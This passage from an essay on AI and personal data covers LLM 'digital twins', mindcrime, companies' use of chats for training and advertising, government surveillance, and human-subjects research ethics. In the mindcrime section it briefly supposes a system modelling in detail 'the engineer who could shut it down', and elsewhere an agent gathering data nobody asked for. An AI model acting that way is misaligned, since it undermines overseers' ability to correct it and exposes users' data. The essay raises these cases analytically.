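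On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, the simulations predicted the person's actual answer 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so Park and colleagues emphasise the ratio of the two, 85%. But simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology already scored 71% on this measure, so two hours of interview added about 14 points. In economic games played for real money, the interviews made no significant difference to the size of the errors.

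In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model, GPT-4.1, all of that person's answers. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies, whose 164 outcomes they had registered in advance, and put the same questions to the twins. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

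Their accuracy score is 1 if every twin gives exactly its human's answer, and falls as the answers move apart on the scale. The twins scored 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so almost 500 further answers about each person added almost nothing to accuracy, and the difference could easily be chance. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

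The twins did help somewhat with ranking people, such as telling which of two people would be keener on a job. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they compared a person's answers across many questions. A model can do well on that measure by predicting what nearly everyone would say, such as that they like holidays and dislike litter. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is the comparison an agent would need to tell anxious parents from practical ones.

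Even the twins' average answers were poor, missing the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. The researchers estimate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people. The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they simulated and showed more knowledge. The twins rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive than those people did, which is a problem if an assistant might consult a simulation of its user instead of asking her whether she minds.

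Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked how far such twins could reduce the number of real participants needed. In principle, a researcher can survey fewer people, add the twins' predictions for others, and use the people surveyed to correct the twins' average error. The share of statistical noise this removes is at most the square of the correlation between twins and humans within the same experimental group.

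Suppose a study needs 1,000 people and gets 900. To make up the shortfall, the twins must remove at least 10% of the noise, which requires a correlation above 0.316, since 0.316² is about 0.10. Wang and colleagues looked at 12 classic experiments with the same public twins. The highest correlation was 0.26, so the twins could not have made up a 10% shortfall in any of them. That correlation would reduce the number of people needed by at most 67 in 1,000, and the median correlation, 0.028, would reduce it by less than one.

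In one of these experiments, which tested whether the wording of a choice affects what people choose, the human effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' effect was 0.94. Judged by the averages alone, this was a success, but the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could not be used to predict which people would respond more strongly. Wang and colleagues then tried a more favourable case, Americans' beliefs about the opposing political party, where the model knew each person's party. The newer GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22, but the largest reduction in noise for any model was only 6.9%, even under idealised conditions.

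Models do much better at predicting what happens on average in an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate the responses of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had more than 105,000 real participants. The simulated effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

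The best recent result comes from models that forecast effects directly, without simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. For 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect of the other papers.

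Most effects in such studies are small, so always predicting zero would also have produced fairly small errors. Compared with that baseline, GPT-6 Astra reduced the mean squared error, which penalises large misses, by a little under half. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well, giving wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict. Vivalt applies the argument from diminishing returns to human scientists, wondering what is gained from research that only modestly changes what people already expected if models can forecast the results this well.

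An agent might therefore estimate fairly well whether message A or message B works better on parents in general without experimenting on anyone. It would still need data on individual parents to find out which ones are anxious.

Thomas Henning and Colin Camerer, economists at Caltech, regard the failures of simulated subjects as problems that researchers will fix in months or years. Yet in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (2026), they report a failure in their own experimental market. Human traders in that market often push the price of an asset to about three times its underlying value before it crashes. Language models kept the price close to that value, in line with textbook advice.

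Better models have improved predictions of averages. On the same 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1. The gains look smaller for predictions about individuals. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no better results overall than with GPT-4.1. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested anything as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between predicting averages and predicting individuals may have narrowed since.

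But someone's answers to 500 questions may not contain enough information to predict her answer to the next one, however capable the model is. If so, a more capable system would still need more data on people, at least on those whose individual choices mattered to its goals.

### The data behind the simulations

Building the simulations took a lot of data on people. The interviews by Park and colleagues came to about 2,100 hours and 6.8 million words. Participants spent nearly 5,000 hours providing the public dataset behind the twins. Testing the twins then required 1,784 of those people to return and answer the new questions themselves. Vivalt's forecasts needed no new participants, but the models had learned from text that people wrote, including reports of earlier experiments on people.

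Some of this effort was unnecessary, which is evidence of diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the survey score fell only from 85% to 79%. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full answers with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins performed about as well. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 people's answers to a single personality questionnaire and had the models fill in nine other psychological scales as those people would. The models closely reproduced how the scales relate to one another across people. A little data on each of many people seems to provide much of what is needed to understand people in general.

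A simulation can also be a new way to question someone who is absent. Whoever held the chemistry teacher's simulation could ask it about her marriage or her politics as often as they liked, and she could not decline to answer. The answers would be personal data about her, though many would be wrong. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that a person's simulation should belong to that person, as their genomic data should. His team restricts access to the simulations and keeps a log that shows participants what theirs have been used for.

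### Mindcrime

Peng and colleagues mention that one attraction of simulated participants is that researchers can put them through harmful situations without ethical risk. Henning and Camerer look forward to experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people. This assumes that a simulation contains no one who could be harmed. The worry about mindcrime is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person.

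To predict exactly how someone would react to a threat, the argument goes, a system might reproduce the processes by which she feels fear and decides what to do. If those processes are enough for experience when they happen in a brain, they may also be enough in a computer, in which case the model would really be afraid. It would not have to be a perfect copy of her, or even resemble anyone in particular, as long as it had whatever makes a being matter morally.

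The number of models could be enormous, because nothing limits a system to one per person. A system comparing a thousand versions of a threat might simulate the same frightened person a thousand times and delete her after each run. Many ordinary tasks involve predicting what people will do, so a system could do this without being cruel or interested in psychology.

Many philosophers hold that simulating fear on a computer does not produce fear, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Even if they are wrong, a capable system might not build models detailed enough to raise the question, because detailed simulation takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary for good prediction. GPT-6 Astra forecast the effects of economic programmes from their written plans, without simulating the participants. Alexander suggests that a system might instead use crude models like the citizens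 of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. And if a person could be in any of a hundred moods, an efficient model can use the probability of each mood instead of simulating them all.

I think this reply works well for averages and less well for individuals. Shortcuts succeed where people's differences cancel out, and the tests of digital twins suggest that the twins do not yet capture what distinguishes one person from another. A system that badly needed to predict one person's actions, such as those of the engineer who could shut it down, would have the most reason to model that person in detail. It might find a shortcut for that too, but a model can leave out much about a person, such as how she digests food or recognises colours, and still keep the parts that make suffering possible.

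One proposed safeguard is to let the system run only programs that a test has certified as definitely not persons. The test could answer "don't know" as often as needed, provided that it never cleared a program that was a person. A test that always answered "don't know" would meet this condition, but it would also rule out every model of a human being, including the harmless ones. A useful test would have to clear the SimCity citizen but not the frightened engineer, and nobody knows how to write one.

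## The view that the motives that matter belong to companies and governments

Many privacy scholars and campaigners think that speculation about what a machine might want to know is a distraction, because companies and governments already want data on people and collect it through AI. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks draws attention away from the harms of systems in use, including companies' mass taking of data. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has called AI a surveillance technology.

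This view has the advantage that nobody has to guess at the motives, because companies publish privacy policies and sell advertisements, and governments sign contracts. Even if OpenAI proved that ChatGPT has no goals, the company would still have the same reasons to record the chemistry teacher's conversations.

### Training future models

Developers need text to train their models, and they admit they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that this shortage gives developers an incentive to collect as much as possible from their own customers. Conversations with customers also show where an answer failed, and competitors can't scrape them.

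King and colleagues read 28 policies and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. For Anthropic, they based this on a change the company announced in August 2025. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Even without those details, a description like the teacher's can identify someone. Four of the six also appeared to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in.

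AI companies usually do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI, for example, does so only if they opt in. For individuals, sharing is on by default, even for those who pay for Plus or Pro, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. So the company can evidently run the service without training on a customer's chats, and does so for customers with more bargaining power.

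Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that it may now train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic asked existing users to choose in a pop-up window, and they had to do so by 8 October 2025 or soon after to keep using Claude, its assistant. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic had been the last major provider not to train on consumers' chats by default.

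Opting out can mean losing a useful feature, and it does not always prevent training. Turning off Google's "Keep activity" setting stops Google from training on future chats, but it also stops Google from saving them for the user, so the teacher could no longer go back to last week's lesson plan. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

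A user who changes her mind about sharing her data can affect only future training. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to keep a deleted chat out of later training, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep her data in de-identified form for up to five years. When its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven.

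### Memory and personalisation

An assistant that remembers the teacher's pupils, her sister and her sleep is more useful to her than one that starts over each evening. It is presumably also harder to leave, which is how memory makes money for a company that sells subscriptions. Google now lets people import their chats from other companies' assistants, which makes it easier to switch to Google and gives Google years of conversations at once.

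Memory covers more than what people say in the chat. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a man who needs his minivan's licence plate number, which Gemini, Google's assistant, finds in a picture in his photo library. Google says it trains the model on prompts and replies, after filtering or obscuring personal data in them, and not directly on the photos or emails. But a reply may repeat what was in a photo or email, so how well this protects him depends on the filter.

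Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, updated in October 2026, describe the rest fairly frankly. With Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. After a user deletes an email, Gemini's answers may take days to change. Deleting a chat does not delete the copy that a human reviewer has already seen, which Google separates from the account and keeps for up to three years. When a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact, Google processes the contact's data too. For users in the European Union and Britain, Google gives "legitimate interests", its own and those of others, as the legal ground.

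### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear below replies for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI selects them using the current conversation and the advertiser's targeting choices and bid. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the advertisements that the user has hidden or clicked.

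Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but don't see the chats. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* allows the company to receive information from advertisers about what people bought, which helps it show that an advertisement worked. The trade publication EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* adds that OpenAI shares device identifiers for users who do not opt out. OpenAI says it shares data with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites.

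At the launch, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views, or six cents a view, with a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land, a site about online advertising. The Keyword cites a report in Adweek that OpenAI aims for about $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If it still had 1.2 billion weekly users in 2030, it would need about $83 a year from each, or nearly four views a day at the launch price, counting users on plans without advertisements. OpenAI could reach the higher target with more users, more advertisements or higher prices, and knowing more about the people who see the advertisements is an obvious way to raise prices. The targets do not prove that OpenAI will collect more data, but they would give it an incentive to do so.

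OpenAI places no advertisements near conversations about health or politics. This rule covers only where advertisements appear, and *Ads in ChatGPT* does not rule out using what the teacher wrote about her insomnia to choose one beside a later chat about holidays. OpenAI also avoids showing advertisements to minors, but to do so it has to profile adults too, because it estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and the hours at which they use ChatGPT.

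Meta's business already depended on advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to choose both the posts and the advertisements they see. MacRumors (2025) reported that people could prevent this only by not using the AI, though Meta says it does not target advertisements by health, political views, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics. Fortune (2025) noted that the European Union, Britain and South Korea were exempt, "at least initially". OpenAI is also more cautious in Europe, where its *Europe privacy policy* makes personalised advertisements depend on the user's consent.

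Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements, and that it will tell users clearly if this changes. But the same personal data can be used for advertising through another Google product. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, someone who connects their photo library to Google Search may get content, "including ads", that Search has personalised with those data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeated in July 2026 that the company does not sell users' data and that Claude remains free of advertising. This removes ad targeting as a motive for collecting data, but other motives remain.

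| Company | Training on consumers' chats | Way to refuse training | Retention | Chats and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | A setting | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Used on the free and Go plans |
| Anthropic | Unless the user turns it off | A setting | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years if the user allows training | No advertisements |
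| Google | On by default | Turning off "Keep activity", which also ends saved chats | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Gemini chats not used |
| Meta | On by default (May 2025) | No clear route (May 2025) | As long as Meta needs them (May 2025) | Used since December 2025, outside some regions |

### Studying users in aggregate

Companies also want to know what people in general do with their assistants. Anthropic studies this with a tool called Clio. Claude summarises each conversation in a large sample, under instructions to leave out private details. Software groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups that are too small, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. Anthropic's analysts see a heading such as "writing chemistry worksheets" and a count, without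 opening the teacher's chats.

In a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, researchers at OpenAI and several universities took a similar approach. Software stripped identifying details from a sample of messages, and language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose. The researchers worked with the labels and did not read the messages. By mid-2025, more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. To compare occupations, the researchers matched some users with employment records inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

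These measures protect people fairly well from a curious analyst, but they do not reduce what the company holds, because the original chats stay on its servers for the usual time. An automated filter can also miss a detail that identifies someone only in combination with others. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of accounts that were producing spam, and removed them, so the company can trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it when it has a reason to.

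Anonymity also does not stop a company from using what it learns on the people it learned it from. If aggregate data showed that people who write at three in the morning rarely cancel a subscription after a sympathetic reply, the company could act on this without knowing who those people were. Opting out may not help either. Google's settings do not control its use of chats to create anonymised data, and OpenAI reserves the right to share de-identified data with third parties, though it commits not to re-identify the data.

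### Governments

Governments have always had reasons to watch people, such as catching criminals and spies or keeping track of opponents, but they lacked staff. As an invented example, suppose an agency holds 500 records on each of a million people, and an analyst needs ten seconds to read one. Reading them all would take about 1.4 million hours, which is a year's work for nearly 700 people. If an AI system could read a record for a tenth of a cent, the same job would cost $500,000. The agency could also repeat it every month and ask a different question each time.

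Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Department, signed in July 2025, prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term.

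In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to support the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this scattered, individually harmless data "into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so his refusal would do little to protect people outside the United States.

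The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. The Department wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes. Its denial contradicts Amodei's complaint less than it seems to, because he was objecting that a great deal of surveillance is lawful. Under the Department's term, the only limits on using Claude to study Americans would have been the law and the Department's own restraint. The dispute is good evidence that a government did not want a company to set the limit, but it is not evidence of a surveillance programme.

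In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the Department had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Department can keep Claude out of its systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic disagreed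 and was considering further review.

Governments can also obtain data that companies have collected. OpenAI's policy allows it to share personal data with authorities when the law requires it or when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Officials could later ask for any chat that a company keeps for training or advertising.

### Replies to this view

Companies such as OpenAI answer that training on real conversations makes their models more accurate and safer, which is plausible. If an assistant regularly misunderstands questions about medicine doses, its developers are more likely to find out from users' real questions than from a test they wrote themselves. But this justifies collecting some conversations, perhaps from volunteers, and does little to justify including everyone by default or using chats to sell things. In testimony that Stanford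 HAI published, King urged Congress to end automatic enrolment in training and to have developers remove sensitive data before training.

Another answer, which has some merit, is that users accept the exchange. ChatGPT's free users can switch off advertisements in return for fewer messages and features, and someone who knows this and keeps the advertisements has made a choice. An untouched default is much weaker evidence of acceptance, since the user may never have opened the settings. Many of the companion users in the Elon University survey speak openly to AI without much trust in its privacy, and they may be accepting the exchange or merely putting up with it. Even if the teacher accepts the exchange for herself, she can't accept it on behalf of her sister.

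A harder objection to the view that a system's own goals are a distraction is that an agent may gather or pass on data that nobody at the company asked for. Google warns users that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and advises them to supervise its browsing closely. Such a mistake can be explained without a hidden goal. But an agent that misreads its task can break the privacy policy that binds Google's staff without any of them deciding to.

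Gebru, Whittaker and others have good reason to say that organisations' motives are enough to explain nearly all the collection described in these policies. But that isn't a reason to put off examining the system's behaviour. If a model had a goal of its own, much of the information it needed would already be available in a memory file about the teacher, a connected mailbox and months of her chats. Deleting those would protect her from both the company and the system.

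## The view that AI released to the public is an experiment on people

Some scholars argue that a company that improves its AI by watching how the public responds is experimenting on human subjects, and should follow the same rules as other experimenters. Judges, doctors and governments wrote those rules after researchers had killed or deceived the people they studied.

### The codes and the abuses behind them

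In December 1946 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg began to try 23 people, 20 of them doctors, for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. At Dachau, experimenters had subjected prisoners to high-altitude conditions, freezing cold and seawater to learn how to protect German airmen and soldiers. Defence lawyers argued that the good of the state came before that of the individual, and pointed out that American researchers had run malaria experiments on prisoners. The tribunal convicted 16 defendants, seven of whom were hanged.

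The judges also set out ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code and reprinted in *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997). Voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and the person must know the experiment's purpose, duration and hazards. Participants may leave if continuing seems impossible to them. The scientist must be ready to stop the experiment if they find reason to expect injury, disability or death. Shuster notes that no country has adopted the whole Code as law, though a 1966 United Nations treaty includes its consent requirement.

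The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, also in response to the Nazi experiments. The WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* describes the 1975 version as the first major revision, which emphasized informed consent. The current version, from October 2024, covers medical research on people, including research on their identifiable data. Researchers must get free and informed consent and submit their plan to an independent ethics committee before they start. If the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, they must consider changing the study or stopping it immediately. A trial of an assistant's advice on insomnia might count as medical research, but an A/B test of how the assistant ends its replies would not.

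From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, who did not know they had the disease. The researchers withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. The study became public in 1972, and two years later Congress created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces it on its page *Read the Belmont Report*.

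The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. This principle is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits, so researchers should not choose people because they are poor, ill or easy to manipulate.

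The commission also tried to separate research from practice. A doctor who treats a patient solely for the patient's good, with a reasonable expectation of success, is practising medicine, even if the treatment is unusual. Someone who sets out to test a hypothesis and draw general conclusions is doing research. The commission said a committee should review any activity that has an element of research. That rule seems to cover an assistant that tries a gentler tone on the chemistry teacher both to help her and to find out whether it works. But in a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor.

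### What the Common Rule requires

The main American regulation based on these principles is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the revised version, and a later HHS rule (2024) made no substantive changes. Whether the rule protects someone depends on the answers to several questions, taken in order.

The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities also choose to apply it to research they fund in other ways.

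Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A teacher who compares two worksheets to decide which to use next week is not doing research in this sense, but she would be if she wanted to establish which kind of worksheet works for pupils in general. This definition excludes journalism, public health surveillance, legally authorised criminal investigations, and authorised intelligence and defence operations.

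**Are there human subjects?** Human subjects include people whom an investigator interacts with or intervenes on, and any living person about whom the investigator obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. An inference about the teacher's health could therefore bring her under the rule even if she had never spoken to the researcher.

Many surveys and interviews are exempt if nobody can readily identify the participants from the records, or if a leak would not harm them. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who have agreed in advance are also exempt if they meet one of those conditions or pass a limited review of their privacy protections. Researchers may reuse identifiable data without consent if the data are public, or if they record the data without identities and do not contact or re-identify anyone.

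When asking for consent, a researcher must begin with the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. The researcher must also explain the study's purpose and procedures, how long they take, the foreseeable risks and benefits, and how confidential the records will be. People must know that they can refuse or leave without penalty, and the consent form may not ask them to give up legal rights. Accepting a privacy policy when opening an account falls well short of this, because the policy describes no particular study and anyone who refuses usually loses the service.

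An institutional review board, the ethics board for research on people, has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. It checks that the researchers have minimised the risks and chosen participants fairly, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge gained. It also checks consent and privacy, and it can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

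The board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and will not harm the participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, it must also need the data to be identifiable. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell participants about the study afterwards.

If a professor used a federal grant to run the A/B test in which half of an assistant's users get a closing question, she would be doing research on human subjects. The study would not be exempt, because the users have not agreed in advance, so she would have to ask a review board to waive the consent requirement, which it might well do. OpenAI could run the same test with its own money without asking anyone for permission.

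### Why the rule misses most company testing

The main reason the Common Rule doesn't cover a company's tests is that the company pays for them itself. The exception is tests that a federal agency regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does with trials of new drugs. A company can also say that it wants to improve its own product and isn't seeking general knowledge, although a finding about what keeps lonely people talking would probably apply to other products too.

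PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), from an association of research ethics professionals, adds two reasons that also apply to universities. The first is that much AI research uses public or de-identified data, so it is largely exempt from review. The second is that many of the risks affect people after the study, when somebody uses the result. Under the Common Rule, review boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore approve a harmless study of which flattery works best on 200 volunteers without considering what would happen if a company used the result on a billion people.

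Researchers may also treat a board's decision as settling more than it does. Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer make this point in *No Humans Here* with an invented memo in which a university board reviews a study of social media and public health after the fact. They observe that researchers often rely on boards to decide which ethical questions to consider, even when their work falls outside the usual definition of human subjects research.

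### Taylor on generative AI

Linnet Taylor, a professor of data governance at Tilburg University, makes the broadest version of the argument in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. She traces the problem to the software industry's habit of releasing unfinished products in "continual beta" and improving them by watching people use them, a business model that depends on having populations to watch. Her examples include biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, families who get free housing in return for taking part in a marketing experiment, and mobile phone companies that offer their African customers as test subjects to firms with new financial products.

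Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case because nearly everyone is in the test population. Companies are building it into the basic software that other products run on, which would make it hard to avoid. The European Union has paid for facilities where smaller firms can test AI on real people under supervision, but she doubts that such a "sandbox" has any clear boundary when the technology is already everywhere outside it.

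Some of the harm also reaches people who never used the product. Taylor mentions lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations and students who cheated in exams. The lawyers' clients and the honest students in those exams had not agreed to take part, and a better consent form for ChatGPT's users would not have helped them. Taylor therefore objects to rules that make individuals responsible for using AI safely. She wants researchers to identify what generative AI can disrupt and on what scale, and authorities to update their definition of experimentation and hold somebody accountable.

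Taylor uses the word "experiment" very broadly. A product that reaches everyone at once has no comparison group, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT to study whether lawyers would check their citations. The word fits better when a company records how people respond to a version and then revises it. Pollution may be a closer comparison for the harm to courts and schools, since a factory can have obligations to people downstream even if it never studied them. But regulators also require many factories to assess their effects before they open, so she would still have a case for review before release.

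### Joh on police surveillance

In *Police Technology Experiments* (2025), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues more narrowly that when a police force tries out an unproven algorithm on a community, it is experimenting on the people who live there.

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police scored everyone arrested in a four-year period on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The highest scorers were on what became known as the "heat list". Officers visited some of them at home to warn them about future violence, and were also supposed to offer social services. In 2016, the police arrested 280 people with scores, while 26 attended a meeting about such services. A study of the 2013 pilot found no apparent reduction in gun violence, though the pilot may have helped the police solve some shootings. The police then used four more versions of the model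 without evaluating them.

Chicago also paid $33 million over three years for ShotSpotter, which detects gunshots with microphones on buildings and street lights. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts and found evidence of a gun offence in 9.1% of cases. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because a gunshot may leave no evidence. Some officers began to cite an area's history of alerts as a reason to stop and search people there. The city extended the contract in August 2021 and did not stop using the system until 2024.

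In Los Angeles, a programme called LASER was supposed to replace officers' hunches with a score. It gave people points for such things as gang membership and violent crimes on their record, plus one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. The score still partly depended on officers' hunches, because an officer could raise someone's score by stopping them again. One officer told a researcher that he planned to do this.

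Joh concedes that these were not strictly scientific experiments, since the police did not assign anyone at random. The police also learned very little, so the later versions of the heat list hardly qualify as experiments if an experiment requires somebody to learn from the response. She objects that the police imposed the risks of an experiment on people without collecting the knowledge that might have justified those risks. The risks fell mostly on Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods that already had reason to distrust the police, which is the kind of unfairness that the Belmont principle of justice should prevent.

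Joh proposes requiring a police force to show that live testing is justified before it tests such a tool on a community. The force should then state a hypothesis, follow a written plan, evaluate the results and end any experiment that fails. This would require new rules, because the Common Rule excludes data that a criminal justice agency collects solely for authorised criminal justice purposes. Calling the heat list an experiment would therefore not have brought it before a review board.

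### Systems that experiment automatically

Chicago's officials chose to buy ShotSpotter, whereas *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) examines systems that automatically select what to try on whom. Such systems often use a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of a player choosing among the levers of slot machines, which were once called "one-armed bandits".

Suppose an assistant has two replies for people who can't sleep. Reply A has helped 60 of the 100 people who received it, and reply B has helped 4 of 10. Reply A looks better, but ten people are too few to be sure. If we assume every success rate for B was equally likely before anyone tried it, there is still about a 10% chance that B helps more than 60% of people.

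If the algorithm always chose the reply with the better record, it would probably keep sending A and never gather enough data to show whether B is better. So its designers make it explore, for example by sending B to a random 10% of people. Of the next 1,000 people, about 100 then get a reply that is probably worse. If B really helps only 40% of people, it helps 40 of those 100, when A would have helped 60. The algorithm has learned more about B, but 20 people have had a bad night that A would have prevented. If B really helps 70%, the algorithm will eventually detect this and switch to B, which will then help 100 more people in every thousand than A did.

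*AExGym* (2024), a collection of test problems for designing experiments, explains that the chance of getting each version stays fixed in an ordinary A/B test. A bandit can instead send B to fewer and fewer people as evidence against it builds up. Picard argues that this could be fairer to the people in an experiment, because fewer of them get the worse treatment. In the example, if a bandit stopped sending B early, five people might lose a night's sleep instead of 20.

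But a bandit experiment has no written hypothesis or end date, so an ethics board could review only the algorithm itself. Bird and colleagues consider this urgent because such systems are spreading to services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. Testing a slower route might kill a patient if it delays an ambulance, even if it only inconveniences other drivers.

They apply the three Belmont principles to users. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, which is difficult if they don't know that the system is exploring. Beneficence means minimising the risk to them, for example by ruling out options that could do serious harm. Justice means sharing the risk fairly, which is easy to overlook. A bandit algorithm that adapts to different kinds of people has the most to learn about those it has the least data on, so a system trained mostly on English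 speakers might experiment more on everyone else without anyone intending it.

The company's engineers choose what counts as success for this kind of bandit algorithm and how much it explores, so they are responsible for the experiment even though none of them picked the people who got reply B.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports this experiment, which tested whether emotions spread online. Facebook's software left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. For comparison groups, it left out a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in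 the users' own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The largest effect was about one word in a thousand, but the researchers pointed out that even a small effect adds up across a network of that size. They measured what people wrote, not how they felt, so a user with a gloomier feed may have felt the same as before and just decided not to post something cheerful.

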